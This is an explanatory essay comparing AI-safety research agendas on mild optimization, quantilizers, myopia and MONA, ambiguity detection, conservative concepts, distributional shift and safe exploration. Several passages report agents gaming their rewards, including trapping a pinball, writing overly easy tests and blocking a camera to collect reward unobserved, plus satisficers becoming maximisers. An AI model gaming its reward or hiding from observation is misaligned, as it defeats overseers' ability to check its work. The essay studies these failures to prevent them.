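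Drexler's services list has no item on avoiding side effects. Its bounds on tasks and resources limit how far damage can spread, which may be nearly enough for a translation service. But a robot carrying a box across a room also has a bounded task, and it can still break a vase on the way. Drexler's predictive models of human approval could help a planner reject harmful plans, so they are another way to avoid the side effects described in Concrete Problems.

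With low impact as the property to match, the verdicts are:

| List | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 2015 corrigibility desiderata | Absent |
| Task-AGI list | Same, as "safe impact measure" |
| Concrete Problems five | Low impact is a means to its item "avoiding negative side effects" |
| MIRI eight | Same, as "impact measures" |
| Services list | Absent; bounded tasks and resources do part of the work |
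| 2022 corrigibility principles | Same, as "low impact" |

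## Bounded goals and limited effort: mild optimization

An impact penalty gives a system a reason to disturb less of the world, but not to stop working. The lists include four ideas meant to give it a reason to stop. They are easy to confuse because each amounts to telling the system to do less.

- A *taskish* goal can be finished. Some limited amount of work satisfies it as fully as any amount could.
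- *Mild optimization* limits the search. The system takes a plan that is good enough and does not look for a better one.
- *Bounded utilities and probabilities* limit the stakes. No outcome counts as enormously better or worse than ordinary ones, and the system does not plan around extremely unlikely events.
- *Myopia* limits the horizon. The system works for the results of its current stage and gives no weight to what happens afterwards.

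A chess program with two minutes for a move has a bounded task and stops on time. But it spends those two minutes looking for the best move, so it is not mild, and it looks as far ahead as it can, so it is not myopic.

### Filling a cauldron

A task, as Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines it, is a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. An order for as much pink as possible plainly fails the definition, but some goals look bounded and fail too. In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the workshop. Suppose the broom maximises the expected value of

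$$U = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the cauldron is at least 90\% full by 1 p.m.}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The goal concerns one cauldron, has a deadline, and has a maximum score of 1. But the broom can never be certain that the cauldron is full, because its camera or memory may be faulty. Another bucket of water raises the probability of success from, say, 0.9999 to 0.99991, so the broom pours it, and the same reasoning applies to the next bucket.

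The repair changes the decision rule but not the utility function. If the broom may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it can find such a plan, execute it and stop. Yudkowsky thought that, as far as anyone knew, this rule was taskish. It is still not safe, because a plan that floods the workshop also meets the 0.95 threshold, and so does a plan that fills the cauldron on time and destroys the world after 1 p.m.

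The rule also has to hold for processes inside the system. A broom with a bounded goal may contain a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible, with no natural stopping point. The 2022 entry on taskishness therefore bounds every piece of thinking, as the full text in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* explains. The machine lists ten members of a category rather than all of them, and it searches for a strategy until it finds one or five minutes have passed. In programming terms, it has "for" loops, which run a set number of times, and no "while" loops, which run until some condition is met.

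Drexler achieves a similar result with external limits, set by whoever supplies and pays for the computing power his services use. A broom with only twenty buckets of water stops after twenty, whatever its utility function. This limit is robust as long as the system cannot get more buckets. Yudkowsky puts the bound in the goal because his definition has to work even for a system that could get more.

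### Why a satisficer is not enough

Herbert Simon called accepting a good-enough option *satisficing*, and Bostrom suggested that AI systems satisfice expected reward instead of maximising it. Taylor and colleagues thought this would work if the system came across easy strategies before extreme ones, but that order isn't guaranteed. Suppose a clever system has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips and can accept any strategy with a 99.9% chance of success. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible. That strategy probably has a better than 99.9% chance of yielding at least 1,234,567, so the system accepts it. The threshold sets a minimum but doesn't exclude excessive plans, and Bostrom acknowledged this flaw.

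One of the plans it lets through is for the system to stop being a satisficer. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, compared the expected utility of a world that contains an agent maximising $U$ with that of a world where the same agent satisfices $U$:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{maximiser}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{satisficer}]$$

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected $U$, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Unless other agents punish maximisers, a satisficer therefore never lowers its expected $U$ by becoming a maximiser. If the satisficer's own plan would be complicated and it can easily rewrite itself as a maximiser, doing so is the easier way to reach its target.

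A reader of Armstrong's post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally is a satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips. On a game show, she gets 8 paperclips if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, he offers her 10. Sally knows that she will accept the 9, because 9 meets her target, so her expected total before the toss is $(8+9)/2 = 8.5$, which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and expect $(8+10)/2 = 9$, so Sally meets her target if she becomes one before the toss.

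One reader objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has nothing to gain from becoming a maximiser. Another argued that contentment belongs inside the utility function, so that 9 paperclips and 10 count the same and the satisficer has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that this describes a maximiser with a bounded utility function, which brings back the problem of the broom and its extra buckets. The objection about thresholds seems right, and it makes the post's title a little too strong. Often a satisficer would be indifferent to becoming a maximiser, which still gives little assurance that it will stay a satisficer.

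Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes a satisficer as reflectively consistent, since it approves of its own way of thinking, but not *reflectively stable*, since it approves of other ways too. Even without rewriting itself, it could build a separate maximiser to do the work, because that might be less trouble. A workable definition of mildness therefore has to count the effort of any machine the satisficer builds as well as its own.

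### Quantilizers

The best-known alternative is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. It starts from a base distribution $D$, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as a human's. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability, and picks at random from the remaining actions, weighted by $D$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the base distribution. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions that the base distribution could produce.

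The useful property follows from the way it picks. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal definition. An action above the cutoff has probability $D(a)/q$, an action below it has probability zero, and the action at the cutoff gets whatever remains, which is never more than $D(a)/q$. So for every action

$$Q(a) \leq \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a) \geq 0$ be a cost that the utility function leaves out, such as harm to bystanders. Nobody has to know what $c$ is. The expected cost of the quantilizer is

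$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c]$$

The expected cost of a $q$-quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times the expected cost of the base distribution. If $q = 0.01$ and the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.001, the bound is $0.001/0.01 = 0.1$.

An example with 1,000 equally likely plans for painting a car shows where the 0.1 comes from. One plan is a catastrophe with a cost of 1, and the rest have a cost of 0. Someone who picks a plan at random causes the catastrophe one time in 1,000. If the catastrophic plan also scores highest on the stated goal, a maximiser picks it every time. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks at random among the ten best plans, so it causes the catastrophe one time in ten. This is the worst case, and its expected cost of 0.1 equals the bound.

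The same inequality explains why a quantilizer is less likely than a satisficer to hand over to a maximiser. If the base distribution gives "build a maximiser" a probability of one in a million, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ chooses it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. Maximising is a good way to satisfice, as MIRI put it in announcing Taylor's paper, but not necessarily a good way to quantilize.

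The method then depends on the base distribution. Taylor and colleagues named this as the main problem, because a random action from the base distribution has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. For painting a car, human behaviour might be good enough. The method is weakest on the tasks for which people would most want a powerful AI, such as curing a disease that nobody has cured. Perhaps one human-like plan in a million would work, so $q$ has to be about one in a million, and the bound becomes a million times the base cost. With a base cost of 0.001, the bound is 1,000, which guarantees nothing if the worst possible outcome costs 1.

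MIRI reported that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the increases in probability multiply across choices. If a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ makes ten choices separately, a particular sequence of ten actions can be up to $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, times as likely as under the base distribution, so there is effectively no bound on a harm that takes ten steps to bring about. Choosing one ten-step policy at the start keeps the factor at 100, but requires a base distribution over whole policies.

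Carey adds that the guarantee assumes the part of the goal the designer left out can be very negative but only mildly positive, so the stated score may greatly overrate an action but cannot underrate it by much. If the left-out part can be hugely positive but only mildly negative, either plain imitation or plain maximisation gives the better guarantee. If it can be extreme in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

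Other designs drop maximisation altogether. SatisfIA's *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes a project on agents whose goals are constraints to meet, called aspirations, rather than an objective function to maximise.

### What happens when a system optimises too hard

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments where the reward given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted. The quantilizers imitated only the best-scoring human demonstrations. Carey compared them with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and with a standard reinforcement learner that maximised the given reward.

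| Environment | Demonstrations | Reward given to the agent | What the designer wanted | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position further to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Stay upright and travel forward | Much better with $q = 0.01$, little different with larger $q$ |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

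The reinforcement learners did badly on the real goal in all three environments. The car parked on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers did better in all three, but they clearly beat simple imitation in only one, and that was not pinball, the only environment where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on samples, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes. The results support limiting optimization more than they support quantilizing in particular.

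Language models provide a cleaner measurement. A *reward model* is a neural network trained on human comparisons to score a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to score well. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how real quality changes as the score rises. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its outputs, and optimised answers against those proxies.

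The proxy's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For *best-of-n sampling*, where the system writes $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most, the large model's score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and larger proxies had higher peaks. At twice that distance the improvement is gone, and further optimization makes the answers worse than the original ones.

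Best-of-$n$ sampling is closely related to quantilizing. No answer can become more than $n$ times as likely as it was originally, because it has only $n$ chances to appear. Best-of-100 therefore obeys the same cost bound as a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve shows that this bound guarantees little about quality, since a system can stay within it and still be well past the peak. The curve also supports the intuition behind mild optimization that most of the benefit comes from the first part of the effort. In practice, the peak is hard to find because the proxy's score alone doesn't show when a system has passed it.

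### Bounded utilities and capped rewards

With any unbounded utility, as with an unbounded impact penalty, tiny chances of huge losses outweigh the task, even if the search is modest. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome scored at minus a trillion counts as an expected loss of 1,000, which is more than anything at stake in filling a cauldron.

The 2022 principles deal with this in one two-part entry. The first part says that utilities should run from 0 to 1 and that the system's ordinary work should cover most of that range. Bounding utilities is not enough, because if every ordinary outcome scored between 0.500 and 0.501, a disaster at 0 would still matter 500 times as much as the difference between doing the job well and doing it badly. The second part sets a minimum probability, for example one in a million. If something less likely than that still seems important enough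 to affect the plan, the system should raise an error. The text treats it as worrying in itself if the system cannot find an adequate plan without considering such events.

The broom's utility never exceeded 1, yet its goal was not taskish, so bounding utility is not enough to make a goal taskish. A probability floor might eventually stop the broom, once its remaining doubt fell below one in a million, but the broom could flood the workshop before then.

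Concrete Problems has no item on mild optimization. Taylor and colleagues cite it when they discuss ambiguity, environmental goals and impact measures, but not mildness. Its closest proposal is *reward capping*, one of several remedies for reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues listed. Capping the maximum reward removes the incentive to pursue strategies with a tiny chance of an enormous reward. They noted that a cap would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing mess, because that earns the ordinary full reward. They also thought it might be necessary to cap the total reward, not just the reward per step. A robot that can earn at most 1 point per step still has a reason to keep going for a million steps.

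Reward capping therefore matches the utility half of the 2022 entry. It comes close to mild optimization only when the cap is on total reward and the robot can be sure of reaching it. A robot that is never quite sure has a reason to keep working, like the broom, to make reaching the cap more likely.

### Short horizons

The 2022 entry on myopia recommends dividing a job into stages and giving each to a separate instance of the machine, which considers nothing beyond the final result of its own stage. Each stage needs a compact description of what it must deliver, so that the next can begin once the result is satisfactory. The entry acknowledges that not every job can be divided this way. When a job can be, an instance that designs a component has no reason to plant something in the design that takes effect three stages later.

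A system that spends only ten minutes on a plan can still plan ten years ahead, so a time limit doesn't make it myopic. Drexler's bounded time covers how long a service works, so it meets only part of the 2022 requirement.

Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method in *MONA*, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at time $t$ with the rewards that follow it, so the agent learns to maximise

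$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Under MONA, the agent learns to maximise only $r_t$ plus an overseer's approval of the action. The overseer may look ahead and judge whether the step will be useful. The agent gets no credit for how things actually turn out later, so training does not teach it to set up a future payoff that the overseer would not have approved.

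In one of the three environments used to test MONA, a language model first writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that easy tests lead to a reward of 1 at the second step, because almost any code passes, and that thorough tests lead to 0.6. Ordinary training favours the easy tests. If an overseer reads the tests first and rates the easy ones 0.2 and the thorough ones 0.9, MONA favours the thorough ones. In the experiments, ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were too easy, and MONA avoided this. In another environment, a grid world, an agent trained in the ordinary way learned to block a camera with a box so that it could keep collecting reward unobserved, but the MONA agent did not.

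MONA targets schemes that take several steps. It does not prevent an agent from cheating within a single step, and an agent trained with it cannot learn from later success that an odd-looking first step was good. Its results therefore depend on how well the overseer can tell useful steps from useless ones. This tradeoff may be acceptable for limited AI, since a system that can surprise its operators only one step at a time is easier to stop.

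### Why low impact does not cover it

The task-AGI list, the MIRI eight and the 2022 principles all have separate entries for low impact and mild optimization, although either property would stop an AI asked to paint one car pink from filling galaxies with pink cars. Low impact specifies a quantity to keep small, while mild optimization limits how hard the AI works on any quantity, including impact. An agent that minimises its impact as hard as it can will search through very unusual plans for tiny further reductions, and if the impact measure has a subtle flaw, that search is likely to find it.

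Mildness alone is not enough either. A mild optimiser might, with little effort, find a plan that still filled galaxies with pink cars, for instance by releasing a self-copying machine. Yudkowsky wanted the two properties combined with a small, clearly achievable goal, so that each would compensate for flaws in the others. He also warned designers against relying on this. They should make each part as sound as they can, with mildness serving as a backup in case they have missed something.

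Optimisation effort is difficult to penalise because nobody has a general way to measure it. Taylor and colleagues pointed to partial forms of mild optimisation already in use. Engineers stop training early so that a model does not fit its training data too closely, and game designers limit how far ahead a computer opponent can search so that people enjoy playing against it. Taylor and colleagues also suggested building versions of Atari games with deliberate glitches, to see which methods produce agents that score well without exploiting the glitches.

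They also observed that many existing systems are mild simply because they are weak. Operators could therefore try to make a system mild by adjusting its abilities until it can only just do the job, but this fails if the system can respond by acquiring more computing power or passing the work to something stronger. They also expected progress on averting instrumental incentives, the reasons an agent has to seek resources whatever its goal, to greatly simplify mild optimization, because a system with no inclination to add to its abilities would stay at the level its operators set.

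| List | Taskishness | Mild optimization | Bounded utilities and probabilities | Myopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 corrigibility desiderata | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Task-AGI list | Absent as an item; the whole list assumes it | Same | Absent | Absent |
| Concrete Problems five | Absent | Absent; reward capping comes closest | Bounded utility is a means to "avoiding reward hacking", as reward capping; bounded probabilities are absent | Absent |
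| MIRI eight | Absent as an item; the May 2016 announcement assumed it | Same | Absent | Absent |
| Services list | Same, divided between "bounded tasks" and "bounded resources and time" | Absent; limits on resources do part of the work | Absent | Absent; limits on time do part of the work |
| 2022 corrigibility principles | Same | Same | Same | Same |

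## Unfamiliar cases: conservatism, ambiguity and distributional shift

A mild system accepts the first adequate plan it finds, but it can still misjudge what is adequate, especially when it meets something its training did not cover. Suppose a cooking robot has learned what food is from examples that did not include a cat. If the fridge is nearly empty, the robot might cook the family's cat. MIRI used this scenario in 2016 to explain two of its eight topics. It also illustrates most of the other items on the six lists that deal with unfamiliar cases.

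| Response | What the cooking robot does | Items on the lists |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and ask | Recognises that its training leaves "Are cats food?" open, and asks | "Identifying ambiguous inductions" (task-AGI list); "inductive ambiguity identification" (MIRI eight) |
| Refuse the odd case | Assumes that cats are not food | "Conservatism" (task-AGI list and 2022 principles); "conservative concepts" (MIRI eight); "whitelisting" (2022 principles) |
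| Perform well anyway | Works out correctly that it should leave the cat alone | "Robustness to distributional shift" (Concrete Problems five) |
| Avoid dangerous trials | Does not cook the cat to find out whether anyone will eat it | "Safe exploration" (Concrete Problems five) |

Refusal suits this robot because wrongly rejecting a vegetable does much less harm than wrongly accepting something that isn't one. The same rule is dangerous for categories of things a system must protect. A delivery robot with a narrow concept of "person" might not brake for somebody in a carnival costume. Designers therefore have to know which mistake is safer for each category. A narrow concept is safer mainly for things the system makes or uses.

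### The tank classifier

The standard example of ambiguity is a story about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. As Taylor and colleagues retold it, the network did so well after so little training that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that all the Soviet tanks in the pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

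The details vary between tellings, and Arbital presents the story as an old fable. But the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a similar case in his own laboratory. His group had prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier identified the bugs by the size of the air bubbles in the slides.

This is an *inductive ambiguity*, where the training data fit more than one plausible concept. Preferring the simplest concept doesn't help, because brightness is much simpler than tank type. A person who looked through the photographs might ask whether the army meant the tanks or the weather, and the goal is a system that does the same.

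Ordinary methods for choosing questions may not achieve this. In Arbital's example, the pictures of tanks are all sunny and the pictures of empty forest are all cloudy, and the AI has already settled on brightness as the difference. To find how bright a picture must be, it shows the user random patterns of medium brightness. The user doesn't understand what is being tested and truthfully answers that these aren't tanks. The AI infers that tanks require strong sunlight, which gives it a very precise boundary for the wrong concept. A useful question would show a picture that the two concepts classify differently, such as a tank on a cloudy day.

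### "Knows what it knows" learning

One branch of learning theory represents ambiguity as disagreement between concepts. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) presents a framework for learners whose exploration affects which examples they see. A KWIK learner, named after the paper's title, may decline to answer but must not answer wrongly. In the simplest version, it starts with $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true, and each hypothesis gives a definite answer for every input.

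1. An input arrives, and the learner works out the answer under each remaining hypothesis.
2. If all the answers agree, the learner gives that answer. It must be correct, because the true hypothesis is still on the list.
3. If the answers differ, the learner outputs $\bot$, which means "I don't know", and a human supplies the right answer.
4. The learner crosses out every hypothesis that gave a different answer from the human's.

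Each question removes at least one hypothesis and never removes the true one, so the learner asks at most $N-1$ questions and makes no mistakes. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) credits this bound to Li and colleagues. If every question eliminated half of 1,000 hypotheses, ten questions would be enough, but the learner can't count on this because it doesn't choose its inputs.

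For the tanks, let $h_1$ be "the user cares about tank type" and $h_2$ be "the user cares about brightness", where bright means Soviet.

| New picture | Answer under $h_1$ | Answer under $h_2$ | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tank, sunny | Soviet | Soviet | Answers "Soviet" |
| American tank, cloudy | American | American | Answers "American" |
| American tank, sunny | American | Soviet | Asks; the human answers "American", which eliminates $h_2$ |
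| Soviet tank, cloudy | Soviet | (eliminated) | Answers "Soviet" |

The learner asks one question, which is $N-1$ for two hypotheses, and from then on it ignores the weather.

The bound of $N-1$ holds only when the answers are definite. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes a version in which the true answer is a probability, such as a 90% chance that a person would label a picture "cat". The learner loses if its estimate is off by more than a set margin $\varepsilon$, and when it asks, it sees only a single label, like one flip of a weighted coin. If one hypothesis gives 90% and another gives 50%, the label "cat" is compatible with both, so the learner needs several labels before it can drop either.

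KWIK's major advantage over most methods that come with a guarantee is that it does not assume that inputs after deployment resemble the training inputs or arrive independently of one another. Taylor and colleagues imagined the Soviets disguising their tanks as American ones once they learned about the classifier. That would break a guarantee that assumes similar data, but a KWIK learner would still be safe if its list of hypotheses included the right one. They also considered *conformal prediction*, which outputs a set of possible answers that contains the true one, say, 95% of the time. They rejected that level of reliability for systems in which a single error could be disastrous.

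### What goes wrong with large models

The guarantee depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the true hypothesis is on the learner's list. Suppose the army wants only tanks that still work. The type and brightness hypotheses both label a burnt-out American tank under cloud "American", so the learner confidently gives the wrong answer without asking. According to MIRI, the actual universe won't be among a system's hypotheses, because the hypotheses have to fit inside the system.

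A longer list makes this failure less likely but leads to more questions. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives a very simple class of concepts that requires $2^n-1$ examples in the worst case. For example, if a lock has ten switches and only one setting opens it, a KWIK learner may have to ask about 1,023 of the 1,024 settings. A learner allowed one mistake would answer "no" every time and never ask anything.

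A neural network has far more possible settings than the lock. Even with only 1,000 parameters, each limited to two values, it would have $2^{1000}$, which is more than $10^{300}$ and too many for any learner to list. If a list did include every possible rule, then for every new input some surviving rule would give the answer yes and another no, so the learner would ask about every new input. A short list can avoid this, but it risks confident mistakes.

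Researchers have tried to weaken the assumptions. One approach assigns a penalty to each kind of outcome. If the penalty is 100 for a wrong answer and 1 for asking a question, the learner should answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below 1%. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK as the special case in which the penalty for a mistake is infinite, so the learner must be certain before it answers. The paper drops realizability, but its guarantees then concern *regret*, which is how much worse the learner does than the best rule available to it, and a learner with low regret can still make a catastrophic mistake.

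MIRI explored a different assumption, called a *grain of truth*. Let $Q$ be the system's prior, meaning the probability it gives each possible rule $f$ before it sees any data, and let $P$ be an unknown better prior. The assumption is

$$Q(f) \geq \frac{1}{k}P(f) \quad \text{for every } f$$

If $k = 100$, the system may be badly wrong about the world, but the better prior has to make up at least 1% of its beliefs. MIRI reported early results suggesting that, in at least some settings, such a system could avoid catastrophes and do nearly as well as if it had known $P$. This requirement is weaker than having the exact truth on a list, but someone still has to establish that the better prior has that 1% share.

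Language models do not learn from a list of hypotheses, and they may not need one to notice an ambiguity. In a comment on Arbital's page, Paul Christiano argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about a new tank picture. He thought the difficulty was motivation, and wanted to build systems that respect people's preferences about when to ask for clarification.

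Evidence from 2025 suggests that models' ability to notice ambiguity was still a problem too. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) built AmbiK, a text-only dataset of ambiguous instructions to a kitchen robot, because methods for detecting ambiguity had all used different test sets and could not be compared. They reported that such instructions remained a challenge for language models. An ambiguous order is an easier case than the tanks in one respect, since the ambiguity is in a sentence the model has just read rather than hidden in its training data. But a model that guesses at an unclear order may have missed the ambiguity or noticed it and carried on, and Christiano's argument concerns only the second failure. The finding is from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

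### The burrito problem

Asking is not always possible, so the task-AGI list and the MIRI eight also include concepts that lead a system to refuse odd cases by default. The page *conservative concept* gives the example of a task AGI that has to make a safe burrito. Its operators show it five burritos and five other objects. The simplest concept that separates the two groups might allow anything burrito-shaped made mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, including a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin. The operators could add that burrito as a negative example, but then the AI might use ricin, and if they added ricin as well, it might use radioactive iodine.

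Conservatism relies on the positive examples instead. None of the five burritos contained any poison, so a concept that fits tightly around them excludes all three poisons without anyone thinking of them. But a concept can be too tight. Taylor and colleagues considered a system that learns from 10,000 screwdrivers. If it learned the simplest concept, it might make a tiny screwdriver, because tiny ones are cheap. The narrowest concept would cover only the 10,000 it had seen, so the system would report that it couldn't make another.

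The paper considers several ways to find something in between and identifies problems with all of them. A system could make whatever its classifier rates most confidently as a screwdriver, but that search tends to find the classifier's errors. In a well-known example, a network correctly classified a picture of a panda with 57% confidence, then classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence after researchers added a tiny pattern. Training on such pictures helps only partly, because new ones keep turning up. A second network could check whether each new screwdriver looks like the real ones, but it might reject all of them for having a slightly wrong shade of paint.

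Taylor and colleagues also suggested combining conservatism with ambiguity detection, so that a conservative concept could be the set of cases that an ambiguity-detecting system classifies as unambiguously positive. This proposal can be tested on Yudkowsky's number example, in which the operator says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Suppose the system considers three hypotheses.

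| New number | All odd numbers | Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | Primes from 3 to 19 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| 9 | Yes | Yes | No | Ambiguous, so refuse |
| 21 | Yes | No | No | Ambiguous, so refuse |
| 8 | No | No | No | Refuse |

The merger works in this example, since the system accepts 7, which it has never seen, and refuses the strange cases. But adding the hypothesis "only 3, 5, 13 and 19" makes 7 ambiguous too, so the system can't produce anything new. Removing the two narrow hypotheses instead makes it accept $9^{999}$, which is an odd number. The result is conservative only if the designer has already chosen hypotheses that are narrow but not too narrow, and that choice was the original problem. Ambiguity identification is therefore a means to conservative concepts, and a designer could also draw a narrow boundary directly, without a system that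 detects ambiguity.

With or without the merger, a hard enough search may find loopholes in a conservative concept, just as it may in an impact measure. Conservative concepts therefore also work best together with mild optimization.

### Conservative plans and whitelists

*Conservative planning* applies the same preference to methods, because a system could make an ordinary burrito in an alarming way. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build nanomachines to assemble the burrito. In a video game, an AI that can fly but has watched human players walk around would move a box along the ground.

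A system that avoids steps unlike any in earlier plans, or flags them for the operator to check, has some protection if another safeguard fails. For example, if an impact measure has a loophole that permits turning all nearby matter into pink cars, the plan will probably include an unfamiliar step such as taking stars apart. Flagging also lets the operator allow an unusual method when it is better, as it sometimes is when every ordinary method has worse side effects.

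An AI limited to familiar methods can still do terrible things. The page *conservative concept* describes an AI that has to produce smiles and uses only known causes of smiles. It gives people heroin and breeds more humans by pregnancy, rather than inventing new drugs or growing living heads with nanotechnology. The page describes this as closer to the intended goal than covering everything in microscopic smiley faces, which is true but shows how little conservatism achieves when the goal itself is wrong.

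The full text of the 2022 principles, in *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, has separate entries for conservatism and whitelisting. Conservatism covers solutions, where the system should prefer the ordinary, such as an ordinary banana rather than a genetically engineered one. It should not pick the *least* surprising solution, though, because an extremely ordinary solution may be odd in other ways. Whitelisting covers boundaries, which the system should draw by ruling things in rather than out.

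In the burrito example, a list of forbidden ingredients that names botulinum and ricin would still allow iodine-131, whereas a list of permitted ingredients (tortilla, beans, rice, cheese, salt) blocks all three. A conservative concept applies the same approach to the edge of a learned category, so it is a part of whitelisting. But neither 2022 entry replaces the other. A machine that used only permitted ingredients could still make a burrito with half a kilo of salt in it, which conservatism excludes. Whitelisting also covers what the machine may find out, which belongs with limits on knowledge.

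### Distributional shift

Amodei and colleagues considered systems trained on one distribution of data, $p_0$, and then used on another, $p^*$. Their cleaning robot may learn in factories that harsh chemicals work well and then use them in an office, or it may encounter an office pet for the first time and wash it with soap. They wanted a system to perform well often on $p^*$, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can ask for help or act cautiously.

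Taylor and colleagues wrote that this differs only slightly from ambiguity identification and that the underlying technical challenge is the same. MIRI's announcement of their paper made a weaker claim, since its chart of the agendas joins the two with a sign that stands for similarities, some of them very rough. Three cases show how far the two can be treated as one problem.

The example of the American tank in sunshine involves both problems. Such pictures are absent from the training data but common after training, and the training data do not determine how to classify them. A system that solved either problem would have to notice such pictures, so Taylor and colleagues are right in this case.

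A shift can also occur without any ambiguity. Suppose 90% of a robot's training examples come from factories and 10% from offices, and after deployment the proportions are reversed. The robot makes mistakes on 1% of factory floors and 20% of office floors. Its average error in training is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 2.9\%$, but in use it is $0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 18.1\%$. Its developers can predict this increase by *importance weighting*, which multiplies each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. Office examples then count nine times as much and factory examples one ninth as much. The developers can retrain the robot with the same weights without asking anyone for new labels, because the training data already includes labeled office examples.

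Importance weighting assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs change in frequency but the right answer for each input stays the same. Amodei and colleagues worried that nobody can test this assumption without labels from the new setting, so a system that relies on it may fail silently. The method also fails for the sunny American tank, which had zero probability in training, because there is no training example to reweight.

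Ambiguity can also occur without distributional shift. If one tank picture in 1,000 shows an American tank in sunshine, both during training and afterwards, a training set of 100 pictures will contain none about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100} \approx 0.90$). The classifier then lacks an example it needs to resolve the ambiguity.

The two items therefore share only the problem of detecting when the training data are no guide. Training on many different settings may make a system more accurate in new ones without teaching it to recognize that they are new. Unfamiliarity is also a poor test for ambiguity. *Ambiguity Detection* discusses the related problem of classifiers that output "I don't know" for inputs well outside their training set. Such a classifier would flag a photograph of a teapot but might not flag a sunny photograph of an American tank, since the sunshine and the tank are both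 familiar.

Detecting an unfamiliar case also doesn't settle what the system should do next. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that there may be no time to ask a human. A system that controls a power grid can't always wait for an engineer to reply when a region appears to be short of electricity. It needs a cautious fallback, and what counts as cautious depends on the grid.

### Safe exploration

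A system that learns by acting needs to try things it does not yet understand. A bad trial in an Atari game loses some points, but a robot helicopter may hit the ground. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" compares two ways to learn about tigers, buying a tiger and buying a book about tigers. Very little knowledge is enough to see which is safer, but common exploration methods don't use even that much. Some choose actions at random, and one called R-max treats untried actions as if they were very good, so an agent that knows exactly which actions it doesn't understand may seek them out.

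For a helicopter, engineers can write a rule that makes it climb whenever it gets too low. This works while the dangers are few and known in advance. For the rest, Amodei and colleagues listed several approaches:

- The agent can learn from expert demonstrations or in a simulator, where crashes do no damage.
- It can penalise variation in its results or plan for the worst case, and not just maximise the average.
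- It can experiment freely inside a region where every mistake is recoverable, as a drone can when it is high above the ground.
- It can try only actions that a trusted controller could undo. A dive is fine if the controller can still pull out of it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) considers having an agent check with a person before each risky exploratory action, but notes that the agent may take too many of these actions, or take them too quickly, for anyone to review.

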